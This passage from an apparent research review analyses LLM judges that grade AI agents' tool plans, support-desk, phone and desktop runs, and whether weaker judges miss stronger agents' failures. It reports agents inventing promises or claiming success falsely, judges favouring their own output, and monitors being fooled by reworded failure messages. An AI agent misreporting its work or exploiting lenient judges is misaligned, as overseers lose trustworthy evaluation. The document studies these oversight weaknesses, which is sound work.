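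Four of the generators are open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The fifth is GPT-5.4, which is also one of the six judges and so judges its own plans. The other judges are GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What makes a request hard

A pipeline of language models and automatic checks produced the 3,808 records, which cover 15 business areas such as IT support and energy grids. Each record offers 8 to 19 tools, and the correct plan calls two to five of them. The request has an easy, a medium and a hard wording, each vaguer than the last, but the correct plan stays the same. "Hard" here means ambiguous, whereas a hard coding issue in Li's study was one that few agents solved.

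Three language models checked the rewording on 198 records. All three judged the hard wording harder than the medium one in 93.9% of cases, but the medium wording harder than the easy one in only 58.1%. The comparison between easy and hard is therefore the safest.

The same check found a possible problem with the hard requests. All three models agreed in only 76.8% of cases that the hard wording still called for the original plan, mostly because GPT-5.4 objected. If a request has become too vague to show which plan is correct, a generator can lose marks for a sensible plan.

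Verma and colleagues also left out plans that their software couldn't read. This removed about 16% of SmolLM3-3B's output and 10% of Qwen3-32B's, but almost none of GPT-5.4's, so some of the weaker models' most obvious failures are missing.

### The four scores and a worked record

A program compares each plan with the correct one and gives it four scores between 0 and 1.

- Tool choice is 1 minus the number of missing and extra tools divided by the number of tools expected, with a minimum of 0.
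- For parameters, each call gets 1 if its argument names match the correct plan exactly, 0.5 if it adds extra ones, and 0 if any are missing or the tool is not in the correct plan. The score is the average over the calls.
- Order is the number of positions where the plan calls the same tool as the correct plan, divided by the number of calls expected.
- Coverage is the share of the expected tools that appear anywhere in the plan.

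The program checks the names of arguments but not their values. A plan that entered $18 for a purchase of $184 would lose nothing.

The judge gives the same four scores as the program, but can only choose 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Alignment on one score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the judge's number and the program's. Verma and colleagues average this over the four scores and all the records. Because the program can give scores such as 0.33, even a perfect judge couldn't always reach 100%.

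In one hard record, a customer asks whether a purchase of $184.73 on a September morning looks unusual, given that they normally make about five transactions and spend $312.50 a day. The correct plan has three calls, which check the timing, then check the amount, and then combine the two results. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right three tools but checked the amount before the timing.

The program gave this plan 1 for tool choice, parameters and coverage, but 0.33 for order because only the last call was in the expected position. QwQ-32B gave 1 for all four, explaining that the individual checks correctly came before the combined score. Alignment was 0.33 on order and 1 on the other three scores, an average of 83.3%.

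The judge's answer is reasonable, since neither of the first two calls needs the other's result. The judge also followed its instructions, which were to check whether the order was logical, not whether it matched the correct plan position by position. As with GPT-6 Sol and the customer-service rules, part of the disagreement comes from a difference between the judge's standard and the one used for the reference.

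The example also shows a weakness in alignment as a measure. A judge that gave every plan a score of 1 without reading it would also have reached 83.3%. Such a judge's alignment always equals the average score that the program gives the plans, because the distance between 1 and the program's score is what the plan lost. When most plans are mostly correct, the baseline should therefore be far higher than the roughly 50% that Verma and colleagues give for a judge whose answers are unrelated to the plans.

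### Why alignment falls on hard requests

Alignment is lower on hard requests than on easy ones for every pair of generator and judge. The table shows the published results averaged over all pairs and adds a judge that always outputs 1.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges, correct plan shown | 88.9% | 80.9% |
| Six judges, correct plan not shown | 90.5% | 78.6% |
| Always answering 1 | 88.9% | 75.5% |

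When the request is vague, alignment falls by about 12 points without the correct plan and 8 points with it, a 1.5-fold difference that Verma and colleagues report. But alignment also falls by about 13 points for the judge that always answers 1. That judge's behaviour can't change, so its alignment drops because the generators write worse plans.

The judges' lead over the constant judge grows as requests get harder, so the fall in alignment isn't evidence that they become worse at judging. The lead grows from under 2 points on easy requests to about 3 on hard ones when the judges don't have the correct plan, and from zero to more than 5 when they do. Plans for hard requests contain more mistakes for a judge to find.

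### The claimed ceiling of 77–82%

Verma and colleagues claim that all six judges, whatever their size, score between 77% and 82% on hard requests when they don't have the correct plan. They call this a structural ceiling that a more capable judge can't exceed. The next table gives the results behind this claim.

| Generator | Always answering 1 | Six judges, plan not shown: range | Six judges, plan not shown: average | Six judges, plan shown: average |
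|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 77.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 84.3% | 84.6% |

Only 15 of the 30 combinations of judge and generator fall between 77% and 82%. All six judges fall below that range on plans from SmolLM3-3B and above it on plans from Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge's average over the five generators is within the range, from 77.9% for GPT-OSS-20B to 79.7% for GPT-5.4.

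These averages are only 2 to 4 points above the 75.5% of a judge that always answers 1. Differences below about 1.5 points mean little, because weighting the kinds of plan differently can shift the averages by that much. Among the open generators, the judges' alignment also closely follows the constant judge's, and for Llama 3.3 70B it is no higher. The band therefore depends mainly on which generators are in the study, and adding a better or worse one would raise or lower it even if the judges stayed the same.

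On GPT-5.4's plans, the exception, the judges beat the constant judge by almost 7 points, so they do find some genuine faults. Six judges with the same prompt are all close to a very simple baseline, which is disappointing but doesn't prove that no judge could do better. An alignment of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of a judge's scores are right, so the band isn't a limit on accuracy, although Verma and colleagues call it an "accuracy ceiling" in a summary posted with the paper.

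### Do weak judges do worse on strong generators?

Answering this requires ranking the generators by strength, and the obvious measures give different orders. By the program's scores, Llama 3.3 70B is the strongest, while GPT-5.4, a much newer frontier model, comes fourth on hard requests and last on easy ones.

The scoring rules may be part of the reason. If a generator adds one sensible call at the start of an otherwise perfect three-call plan, every later call moves by one position and the order score drops from 1 to 0. As a judge, GPT-5.4 scored the order of its own plans 0.17 higher than the program did, but showed no similar gap for other generators' plans. GPT-5.4 may favour its own plans, or the program may score them too low.

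If the program's scores measure generator strength, alignment mostly rises with strength, from 70.6% for SmolLM3-3B to 84.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. The judges' lead over the constant judge shrinks from 5 points to nothing. That lead would shrink even if the judges' error rates stayed the same, because a better generator leaves fewer faults to find and more correct work for the judge to mark down by mistake. If GPT-5.4 is instead the strongest generator, the judges have their largest lead on its plans. Neither ranking gives clear evidence that judging gets worse as the generator improves.

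The grid allows a more direct test of whether the capability gap matters. If it does, the smallest judge, GPT-OSS-20B, should fall furthest behind the frontier judges on the strongest generators. On hard requests without the correct plan, it instead falls furthest behind on the weakest generators. The three frontier judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, average 2.8 points more than GPT-OSS-20B on SmolLM3-3B's plans and 2.2 points more on Llama 3.1 8B's. On the other three generators, the difference is half a point or less.

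One set of results does fit the capability gap. On easy requests with the correct plan shown, GPT-OSS-20B slightly beats the frontier average on SmolLM3-3B's plans but trails it by 2.7 points on Llama 3.3 70B's. A simpler explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B is stricter and gives many more scores of 0.5, which reduces its accuracy most when nearly all the plans are correct. On hard requests with the correct plan shown, GPT-OSS-20B beats the frontier average for all four open generators.

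AgentJudgeBench finds no clear effect of the capability gap, whereas *Variation in Verification* (2025), which uses a similar grid on reasoning problems, found that stronger generators' errors were harder to detect. But AgentJudgeBench is a weak test of this effect because every judge answers 1 most of the time, which leaves little room for a strong judge to outperform a weak one.

### The judges mostly score too high

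Alignment doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low, so the main results can't be converted into false acceptance and false rejection rates. Other figures in the paper show the direction of the errors.

When the judges didn't see the correct plan, pairs of judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time on average, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.56. These figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement about 83% of the time, which happens if each judge gives a score of 1 roughly nine times in ten. The judges' average score must then be at least 0.9, compared with about 0.83 from the program, so they were too generous.

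The prompt encourages this because it has the judge start from 1 and deduct marks only for a clear violation. When Verma and colleagues had the judge start from 0.5 instead, alignment on hard requests rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B's, but by 1 point or less for the other three generators. They conclude that the prompt matters for weak generators and that task difficulty limits the judges for strong ones. But a stricter prompt had little to correct in the scores for the two generators that the program rated highest, because 1 was usually close to the right score.

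Judges shown the correct plan differ in how generously they score. The published counts of each score imply averages of about 0.89 for QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-OSS-20B averages about 0.83, the same as the program, but it often deducts points from the wrong plans. Its alignment on tool choice is only 71%, compared with 83% to 89% for the other five judges.

GPT-5.4's scores are also close to the program's on average, and its small errors don't show the leniency towards strong agents found in Li's coding study. Among the open generators, it overrates the weakest, SmolLM3-3B, the most (by 0.034) and underrates the strongest, Llama 3.3 70B, by 0.024. A judge that gave every generator similar scores would err in the same direction.

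In *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), judges assessed tool calls without seeing the correct call. Open Qwen3 judges with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with commercial judges more than 80% of the time. Such agreement doesn't establish that a small judge is accurate. When Verma and colleagues hid the correct plan in AgentJudgeBench, agreement among the judges rose from 79.1% to 92.6% because they all gave the same generous answer.

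### Showing the judge the correct plan

The correct plan helped only some of the judges. Across the four open generators and all three wordings, it raised QwQ-32B's alignment by 3.5 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.0. It made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, and it lowered GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

Most of Gemini's loss is in the order score, where its alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues suggest that frontier judges follow the correct plan too strictly and penalise harmless changes of order. This explanation doesn't work as it stands, because the program penalises the same changes, so a judge that strictly enforced the correct order would agree with the program more often.

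The paper's examples also show the reverse problem, in which the judge becomes too lenient. In one, a user asks about cheese left out at 20°C and wants to know how fast bacteria will grow on it, a safe storage temperature and its shelf life. The generator's plan omits the shelf-life call. Gemini gave the order of the calls full marks when it could see the correct plan, and 0.5 when it couldn't. The second score counts as better aligned because it is closer to the program's 0.67, even though Gemini's stated reason was a duplicated call, not the missing one.

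Another test replaced the correct plan with one from a different record. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's alignment was exactly the same as with the correct plan, although a careful comparison should have found almost nothing in common between the plan being judged and the wrong reference, and led to very low scores. QwQ-32B's alignment was almost the same as with no reference plan. Gemini's scores seem to have depended more on the presence of a reference than on its content. The test has a flaw, however, because its figures for the correct plan are up to 3.3 points lower than those in the main results for the same judges and plans.

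The effect of giving the judge the correct plan also depends on how good the generator's plans are. Having the correct plan lowered Gemini's alignment by 5.2 points on Llama 3.3 70B's easy plans but raised it by 2.6 points on SmolLM3-3B's hard ones. This would happen if the correct plan made Gemini deduct marks more freely, which helps when plans contain many faults and hurts when they contain few.

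*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has a judge check plans against a reference, but it doesn't count a departure from the reference as a logic error if the plan is still feasible and meets the task's constraints. That rule would allow checking the purchase amount before the timing, which AgentJudgeBench's order score penalises.

### Rubrics and reasoning

Verma and colleagues compared their detailed prompt, which defines each score, with a short one that only asks the judge to assess the plan. With Qwen3-32B judging Llama 3.3 70B's plans, the detailed prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With QwQ-32B judging SmolLM3-3B's plans, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

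With the rubric, Qwen3-32B reached about 96% on the easy requests and 87% on the hard ones. Without it, the judge would have reached roughly 90% to 92% and 81% to 83%, below the constant judge, which gets 96.1% and 84.5% by always answering 1. Much of the gain may therefore come from the instruction to start from 1, and not from a better understanding of the plans. The same instruction would do harm on SmolLM3-3B's hard plans, which have the lowest scores in the study, and the rubric stopped helping there.

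Written reasoning made almost no difference to QwQ-32B's alignment, changing it by at most 0.3 points in each of 24 comparisons. Reasoning helped a small model far more on JudgeBench. The difference may arise because AgentJudgeBench judges are instructed to ignore argument values and look only at names and structure, which leaves little to reason about.

### The human check

People reviewed the program's scores on 120 hard records and agreed with 445 of the 480 scores, or 92.7%. Agreement was lowest for parameters, at 82.5%. In most of those disagreements, the generator had added an argument that the tool allows but the correct plan doesn't use, and the program had deducted marks for it.

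This supports the program fairly well, though it is probably a little too favourable. Only one person reviewed each record, and reviewers saw the program's score and the correct plan before deciding whether they agreed. They also checked whether a plan matched the expected structure, not whether it would have worked.

Verma and colleagues then replaced the 35 disputed scores with the reviewers' scores and measured the judges again, with the correct plan shown. GPT-OSS-120B was closest to the reviewers at 79.4%, down from 82.2% against the program. QwQ-32B fell from first place to third by the published figures, although it is fourth in the paper's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.3% to 68.0%.

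Some of these changes are too large to be correct. Replacing 35 scores out of 480 can move a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, even if every replacement turns a perfect match into a complete mismatch. Four of the six judges reportedly fell by more than that, and Gemini by 10.2 points. It is also odd that they fell, since the reviewers mostly found the program too strict, and raising its scores should have brought it closer to generous judges. The averages therefore need to be recalculated before anyone chooses GPT-OSS-120B on the claim that it agrees best with people.

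## Phone, desktop and simulated tasks: whether a weak judge lacks ability or evidence

A judge can accept a failed run because it misreads the evidence or because the record it receives omits it. A stronger model would help only with misreading. On web tasks, for example, o4-mini's reasoning ability did not make up for missing screenshots.

To tell whether a weak judge lacks ability or evidence, experiments must change either its model or its input while holding the other fixed. In those experiments, judges need evidence to be accurate, but evidence is often not enough. Some judges that lack it reject successful runs, while others accept failed ones.

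### A simulated support desk

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk that makes the evidence in each run easy to control. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks whether the order qualifies, pays the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. A program then copies a correct run, changes one step and replays the rest, so each faulty run has a correct original. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

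Four of the faults leave the final reply unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order twice instead of reading the policy, asks for the policy on a product that doesn't exist, skips the eligibility check or refunds the wrong amount. In the other two, the agent stops early with a holding message or adds an invented promise to its reply.

Qwen2.5 14B served as two judges. One received only the customer's request and the final reply from each run. The other received every step, with instructions to check each one. A third judge, Llama 3.1 8B, received the same full record and instructions. The table shows how many runs each judge flagged as faulty, with its paired discrimination in brackets.

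| Runs | 14B, reply only | 14B, every step | 8B, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four faults hidden from the reply | 109 of 200 (0.00) | 200 of 200 (+1.00) | 197 of 200 (−0.02) |
| Early stop | 50 of 50 (+0.66) | 48 of 50 (+0.96) | 50 of 50 (0.00) |
| Invented promise | 25 of 50 (+0.16) | 9 of 50 (+0.18) | 50 of 50 (0.00) |
| Correct runs | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The reply-only judge received the same input for each run with a hidden fault as for the clean original. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the originals just as often, so these rates are not evidence of partial detection.

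Paired discrimination shows this. It is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. This is Youden's J calculated on matched pairs that differ only in the inserted fault and its consequences.

The reply-only judge's apparent success came from flagging certain kinds of case even when the agent had acted correctly. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. This made faults that can occur only in refunds seem easier to catch. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the runs with each hidden fault, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

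When shown every step, the same model flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs, though with that sample size the true false-rejection rate could be as high as 3.6%. This judge had different instructions as well as more evidence, so Mohammadi tested the two separately. Telling the reply-only judge to check each step did not help it detect the hidden faults. A judge that saw every step but was asked only about the reply had a paired discrimination of 0.69. It caught every skipped check and every wrong refund, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. The judge therefore needed the evidence, and its instructions affected how much of that evidence it used.

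Llama 3.1 8B had the same evidence and instructions, yet it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which made its verdicts useless. It did use some of the content, since it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs that it flagged. Its small size may not be why the verdicts failed, because the two models come from different families and Mohammadi tried only one prompt for this task.

Even the 14B judge missed plainly visible faults. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although no step mentions one. The judge reviewed all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and reported a confidence of 0.92. It caught only nine of the 50 invented promises, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence about a voucher.

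### Inserted faults and an agent's own mistakes

These figures probably overstate how well the step-checking judge would do on real runs. Every correct run follows the same script, so a missing or repeated step is easy to spot, and each faulty run contains only one fault. In 75 of the hidden-fault runs, the agent also refunds one amount but reports the authorised amount in its reply, which gives the judge a second clue. A real agent would usually report the amount it had refunded.

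Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases to see what errors a model makes when none are inserted. Automatic checks found 13 failures, and the agent stopped early in all of them. The step-checking judge caught six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops in a rerun of the main test. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then given an answer that read like a resolution. The inserted early stops never end that way.

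The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 failures, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checks, while the step-checking judge flagged four. These counts give a J of about 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking judge. With only 13 failures, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the automatic checks can't detect two of the six faults. Still, the step-checking judge didn't have the clear lead here that it had on inserted faults.

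A strong agent's mistakes may be even harder to detect. On coding tasks, judges accepted the stronger agents' failures most readily, and a plausible but wrong patch is a subtler error than forgetting to hand a case to a person. The support desk runs also can't be used to measure a capability gap, because a script produced all of them in the main test.

### The same judge with more of the record

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on runs by real agents. Its dataset, MobileJudgeBench, has 931 runs on simulated Android phones. The runs cover 68 apps, and their tasks come from six older benchmarks. Two to four graduate students labelled each run and settled disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time.

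Four agents attempted the tasks. Their success rates, pooled across the six benchmarks, were 78% for GPT-5 mini, 53% for UI-TARS-72B, 39% for Llama 3.3 70B and 36% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In total, 492 runs succeeded and 439 failed.

Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. GPT-5 mini was the least accurate judge, at 76.4%, when it saw only the last screen, and the second most accurate, at 90.8%, when it saw screenshots from the whole run. The next table gives error rates for GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, calculated from the published precision and recall.

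| Method | Main evidence | GPT-5 mini: successes rejected | GPT-5 mini: failures accepted | GPT-5 mini: J | Qwen: successes rejected | Qwen: failures accepted | Qwen: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screen | 38% | 7% | 0.55 | 17% | 20% | 0.63 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of sub-goals | 36% | 6% | 0.58 | 18% | 22% | 0.60 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screen and a summary of steps | 25% | 9% | 0.67 | 5% | 27% | 0.68 |
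| AndroidArena | Text description of every step | 11% | 12% | 0.76 | 9% | 23% | 0.68 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 5% | 15% | 0.81 | 2% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Simple baseline | Up to 48 screenshots and the actions | 5% | 14% | 0.81 | 8% | 22% | 0.71 |

GPT-5 mini rejected 38% of successful runs when it saw only the last screen. With the simple baseline, it rejected 5%, but its false acceptances rose from 7% to 14%. Most of the wrong rejections based on the last screen therefore came from a lack of evidence, or at least from a reluctance to accept a run without more evidence.

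Qwen gained much less from the fuller record. With the SPA-Bench method, it accepted 40% of the failures, while GPT-5 mini accepted 15%. Both models had the same prompt and the same evidence, including the marked screenshots, so evidence can't explain the difference.

The methods also differ in their prompts, so comparing rows of the table doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence. An experiment with the simple baseline isolates it by varying the screenshots. With three full-size screenshots, GPT-5 mini was right 87.1% of the time and Qwen 83.8%. With 16 screenshots at a quarter of the resolution, GPT-5 mini reached 91.2% and Qwen 86.5%. Even with its best input in this experiment, Qwen was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 mini with three screenshots.

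Raising the limit from 48 screenshots to 192, each at a quarter of the resolution, cut accuracy by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 3.3 for Qwen. Only 12 of the 931 runs contain more than 48 screenshots, so the judges mostly saw the same images at a smaller size that was harder to read. When the judges had three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 1.7 points and didn't change Qwen's.

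It is unclear whether the model or the method matters more in general, because the result depends on which methods are included. Across all 30 judges, the method explains 49% of the variation in accuracy and the model 21%. Without the two A3 methods, which did worst, the method explains 11% and the model 49%. Wang and colleagues treat the smaller comparison as a sensitivity check because they chose to exclude those two methods after seeing the results.

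A newer model isn't always the better judge either. On runs from AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks, GPT-5 mini was right 92.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 88.8% of the time using the same method. Qwen also scored 88.8%, but its precision was 80.2%, compared with 93.7% for GPT-5.2, so a much larger share of the runs it accepted were failures. A 7-billion-parameter agent reached a 42.6% success rate on easy tasks when trained with rewards from GPT-5.2, and 39.9% with rewards from Qwen. That fits the idea that false acceptances harm training more than false rejections do, though the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

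### Strict and lenient judges on phone tasks

Wang and colleagues also studied the runs where at least four of the five methods adapted from older benchmarks gave the wrong verdict. GPT-5 mini had 48 such runs, including 30 successes that it rejected. Qwen had 78, including 71 failures that it accepted. They therefore call GPT-5 mini conservative and Qwen permissive.

The description fits Qwen better than GPT-5 mini. Qwen accepted at least 20% of failures with every method in the table. GPT-5 mini's strictness came partly from the method. It was strict with the methods built around the last screen or a list of sub-goals, but with the two methods that gave it screenshots from the whole run, the share of failures it accepted was larger than the share of successes it rejected.

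The judges rejected the 30 successful runs for several reasons. In 12, they relied too heavily on the last screen, for example when an agent created the right folder and then navigated away. But a run counted only if at least four of the five methods failed on it, and three of the five give the judge the earlier screens or descriptions of them. So in each of the 12, at least two judges missed evidence they could have used.

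In nine other cases, no screenshot confirms the result. One agent added songs to a playing queue without opening the queue, so a judge could see the taps but not whether they had worked. The remaining nine arose because the benchmark and the judges applied different standards. For example, one agent was asked to start a chat and opened a new conversation, which the benchmark counts as success, but the judges expected a sent message.

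Qwen's accepted failures look more like careless reading. In 27 of them, the judges ignored a condition in the task, such as a request for the nearest parking lot, and in another 27 they accepted a partly finished task. In the other 17, the final screen resembled the right one. One agent was asked for the cheapest flight to London. It reached the search results but never picked out the cheapest flight, and the judges accepted the run.

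MobileJudgeBench reports each agent's success rate but doesn't break down judge errors by agent, so its published results don't show whether Qwen, the weakest of the four agents, was especially lenient when judging GPT-5 mini, the strongest.

### Does the agent's final message mislead the judge?

A fuller record could also mislead a judge if it adds the agent's own claim of success. Li tested this with 21 coding agents and 100 issues. For each agent and issue, the judges assessed the patch alone, the patch with the agent's final message, and the patch with a message the same agent wrote about a different issue. The unrelated message shows whether any effect comes from the message's content or just from the extra text.

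Adding the agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, on about 820 failed patches per judge. All three uncertainty intervals include zero, and the highest upper limit is +3.5 points. The unrelated message made no detectable difference either. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

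An average can hide opposite effects on different agents. For Gemini, the change ranged from −20 to +11 points depending on the agent, which is a little more variation than chance would usually produce. This is only weak evidence that the effect differs between agents, because each agent had only about 39 failed patches and there were many such comparisons.

The judges in Li's main coding study never saw these messages, so closing language can't explain their leniency towards stronger agents.

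This seems to conflict with the customer-service experiment in which some verdicts changed after GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure as claims of success. But that rewriting replaced a truthful admission, probably the clearest evidence of failure in the run, with a false claim, whereas Li only added a message. If a coding agent says that the issue is fixed whether or not it is, its message isn't evidence either way, and a sensible judge would ignore it.

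The coding judges could also see the finished product. A customer-service judge has to work out from a series of tool calls whether a refund went through, so the agent's words may influence its judgment more. A closer comparison would apply the same rewriting to the messages of coding agents that admit failure.

### Letting the judge inspect the result

A judge that could open the playing queue would know whether the songs were there. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can gather evidence in this way, using 516 runs of web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state and let the judge examine it with tools. For web research, the judge could run its own searches.

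GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the runs with and without tools. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web research | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
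| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised both averages by about 13 points, while extra reasoning helped less. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did about equally well with and without written reasoning. Letting the judge take more turns with the tools also helped, especially when the initial limit was low.

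Access to the result can at least partly make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek with tools scored about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, which averaged 75.1. But GPT-5 mini with tools scored lower than Gemini in the main comparison, so the paper's claim that its tool-using judges consistently beat the best ordinary ones is too strong.

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepts every run scores 67 when half the runs succeed. Shi and colleagues aimed for a similar balance in the file and database tasks. GPT-5 mini, with tools, scored 67.3 on the database tasks, which is no better than accepting every run would score at that balance.

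F1 doesn't show whether a judge accepted failures or rejected successes, but a very low score can set a minimum on the share of successes it rejected. AJ-Bench has two PowerPoint runs per task. If half of them succeeded, GPT-5 mini's score of 45 without tools means that it rejected at least 42% of the successes, and at least 59% if its verdicts were better than chance. With tools, it rejected at most 38%. It also rejected many successes that it couldn't confirm on phone tasks.

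The results include only 42 PowerPoint runs and 24 Word runs, and the labels for broad web research come from a vote among six language models. The scores also combine the work of several agents, so they show what tools add for a given judge, but not whether tools help more when the agent is stronger.

### Judging long desktop runs step by step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of one model on the same record in *OSWorld-Pro*. Their benchmark has 305 tasks on Linux desktops, with an average of 9.2 subgoals per task that the agent must complete in order. For every step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. A second person labelled the runs independently.

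The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, in order of price and probably of size. Each judge received the whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. The table below shows their scores at maximum reasoning effort. The first four columns give macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. The last column gives the share of subgoals that the judge correctly marked as completed or not.

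| Judge | Subgoal identified | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Subgoals with the right final status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2% |
| Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9% |
| Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1% |
| Second person | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6% |

The smallest judge was almost as good as the largest at deciding whether the agent had completed a subgoal, and judging the whole set cost about $15 with Luna and $250 with Sol. Luna was much worse at recognising progress, by 22 points. Since the judges saw the same runs, this difference comes from the models. (The exact size is less certain, because each answer counts only if the judge got the preceding ones right.)

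Luna and Sol performed almost equally well as agents, completing 74.4% and 74.8% of the tasks by Sol's own verdicts. As with the web judges, how well a model did the tasks poorly predicted how well it judged them.

None of the three was good at recognising subgoals that the agent couldn't complete, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum reasoning effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is partly subjective, because an option may be in a menu that the agent hasn't opened. But the two people usually agreed, which suggests that the record contained enough evidence to decide most cases.

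Small error rates on subgoals also make a mistake more likely somewhere in a long task. OSWorld-Pro counts a task as complete only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal. Sol judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly. If its errors were independent, it would judge every subgoal correctly on only about 58% of tasks with nine subgoals, compared with about 67% for the second person. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, which would make the real figures higher.

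Wang and colleagues then used Sol to score 14 agents, from Qwen 3.6 27B at 10.2% to Claude Opus 4.8 at 77.7%. Sol's agreement with people is a single figure for all the labelled runs, so readers can't tell from it whether Sol is more lenient towards the stronger agents.

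## Whether the decline is gradual or sudden

On web and coding tasks, judges tend to accept a larger share of a stronger agent's failures, which makes them worse at telling its successes from its failures. A team that frequently upgrades its agent also needs to know how quickly this happens. If judges get slightly worse with each upgrade, occasional checks on labelled runs will reveal the trend. If their performance holds steady and then drops sharply, earlier checks won't reveal the coming drop. The agent studies described so far don't show which of these happens, but they suggest that the decline can begin while the judge is still the stronger model, since it also occurred with GPT-6 Sol as the judge.

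### What each shape would look like

Across pairs of agents and judges, a gradual decline means that discrimination (J) falls by roughly the same amount for each equal increase in the capability gap. A sudden decline means that J stays almost level as the gap grows, drops within a narrow range and then stays low. A reasonable definition of "narrow" is that more than half of the total fall happens within a fifth of the range studied.

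The two rows of J below are invented, but they show why the published correlations don't settle the question.

| Agent's success rate | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, gradual decline | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| J, sudden decline | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Both rows fall at every step, so both have a rank correlation of −1 with success. The average of −0.747 for coding agents therefore shows the direction of the change and how consistent it is, but it could fit either a gradual or a sudden decline.

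The choice of capability scale can also affect whether the decline looks gradual or sudden. A nine-point improvement from 50% to 59% raises an agent's odds of success from 1 to about 1.4, while one from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99. If a judge's accuracy fell steadily as the agent's odds rose, a plot against success rate would therefore show a very steep drop at high success rates.

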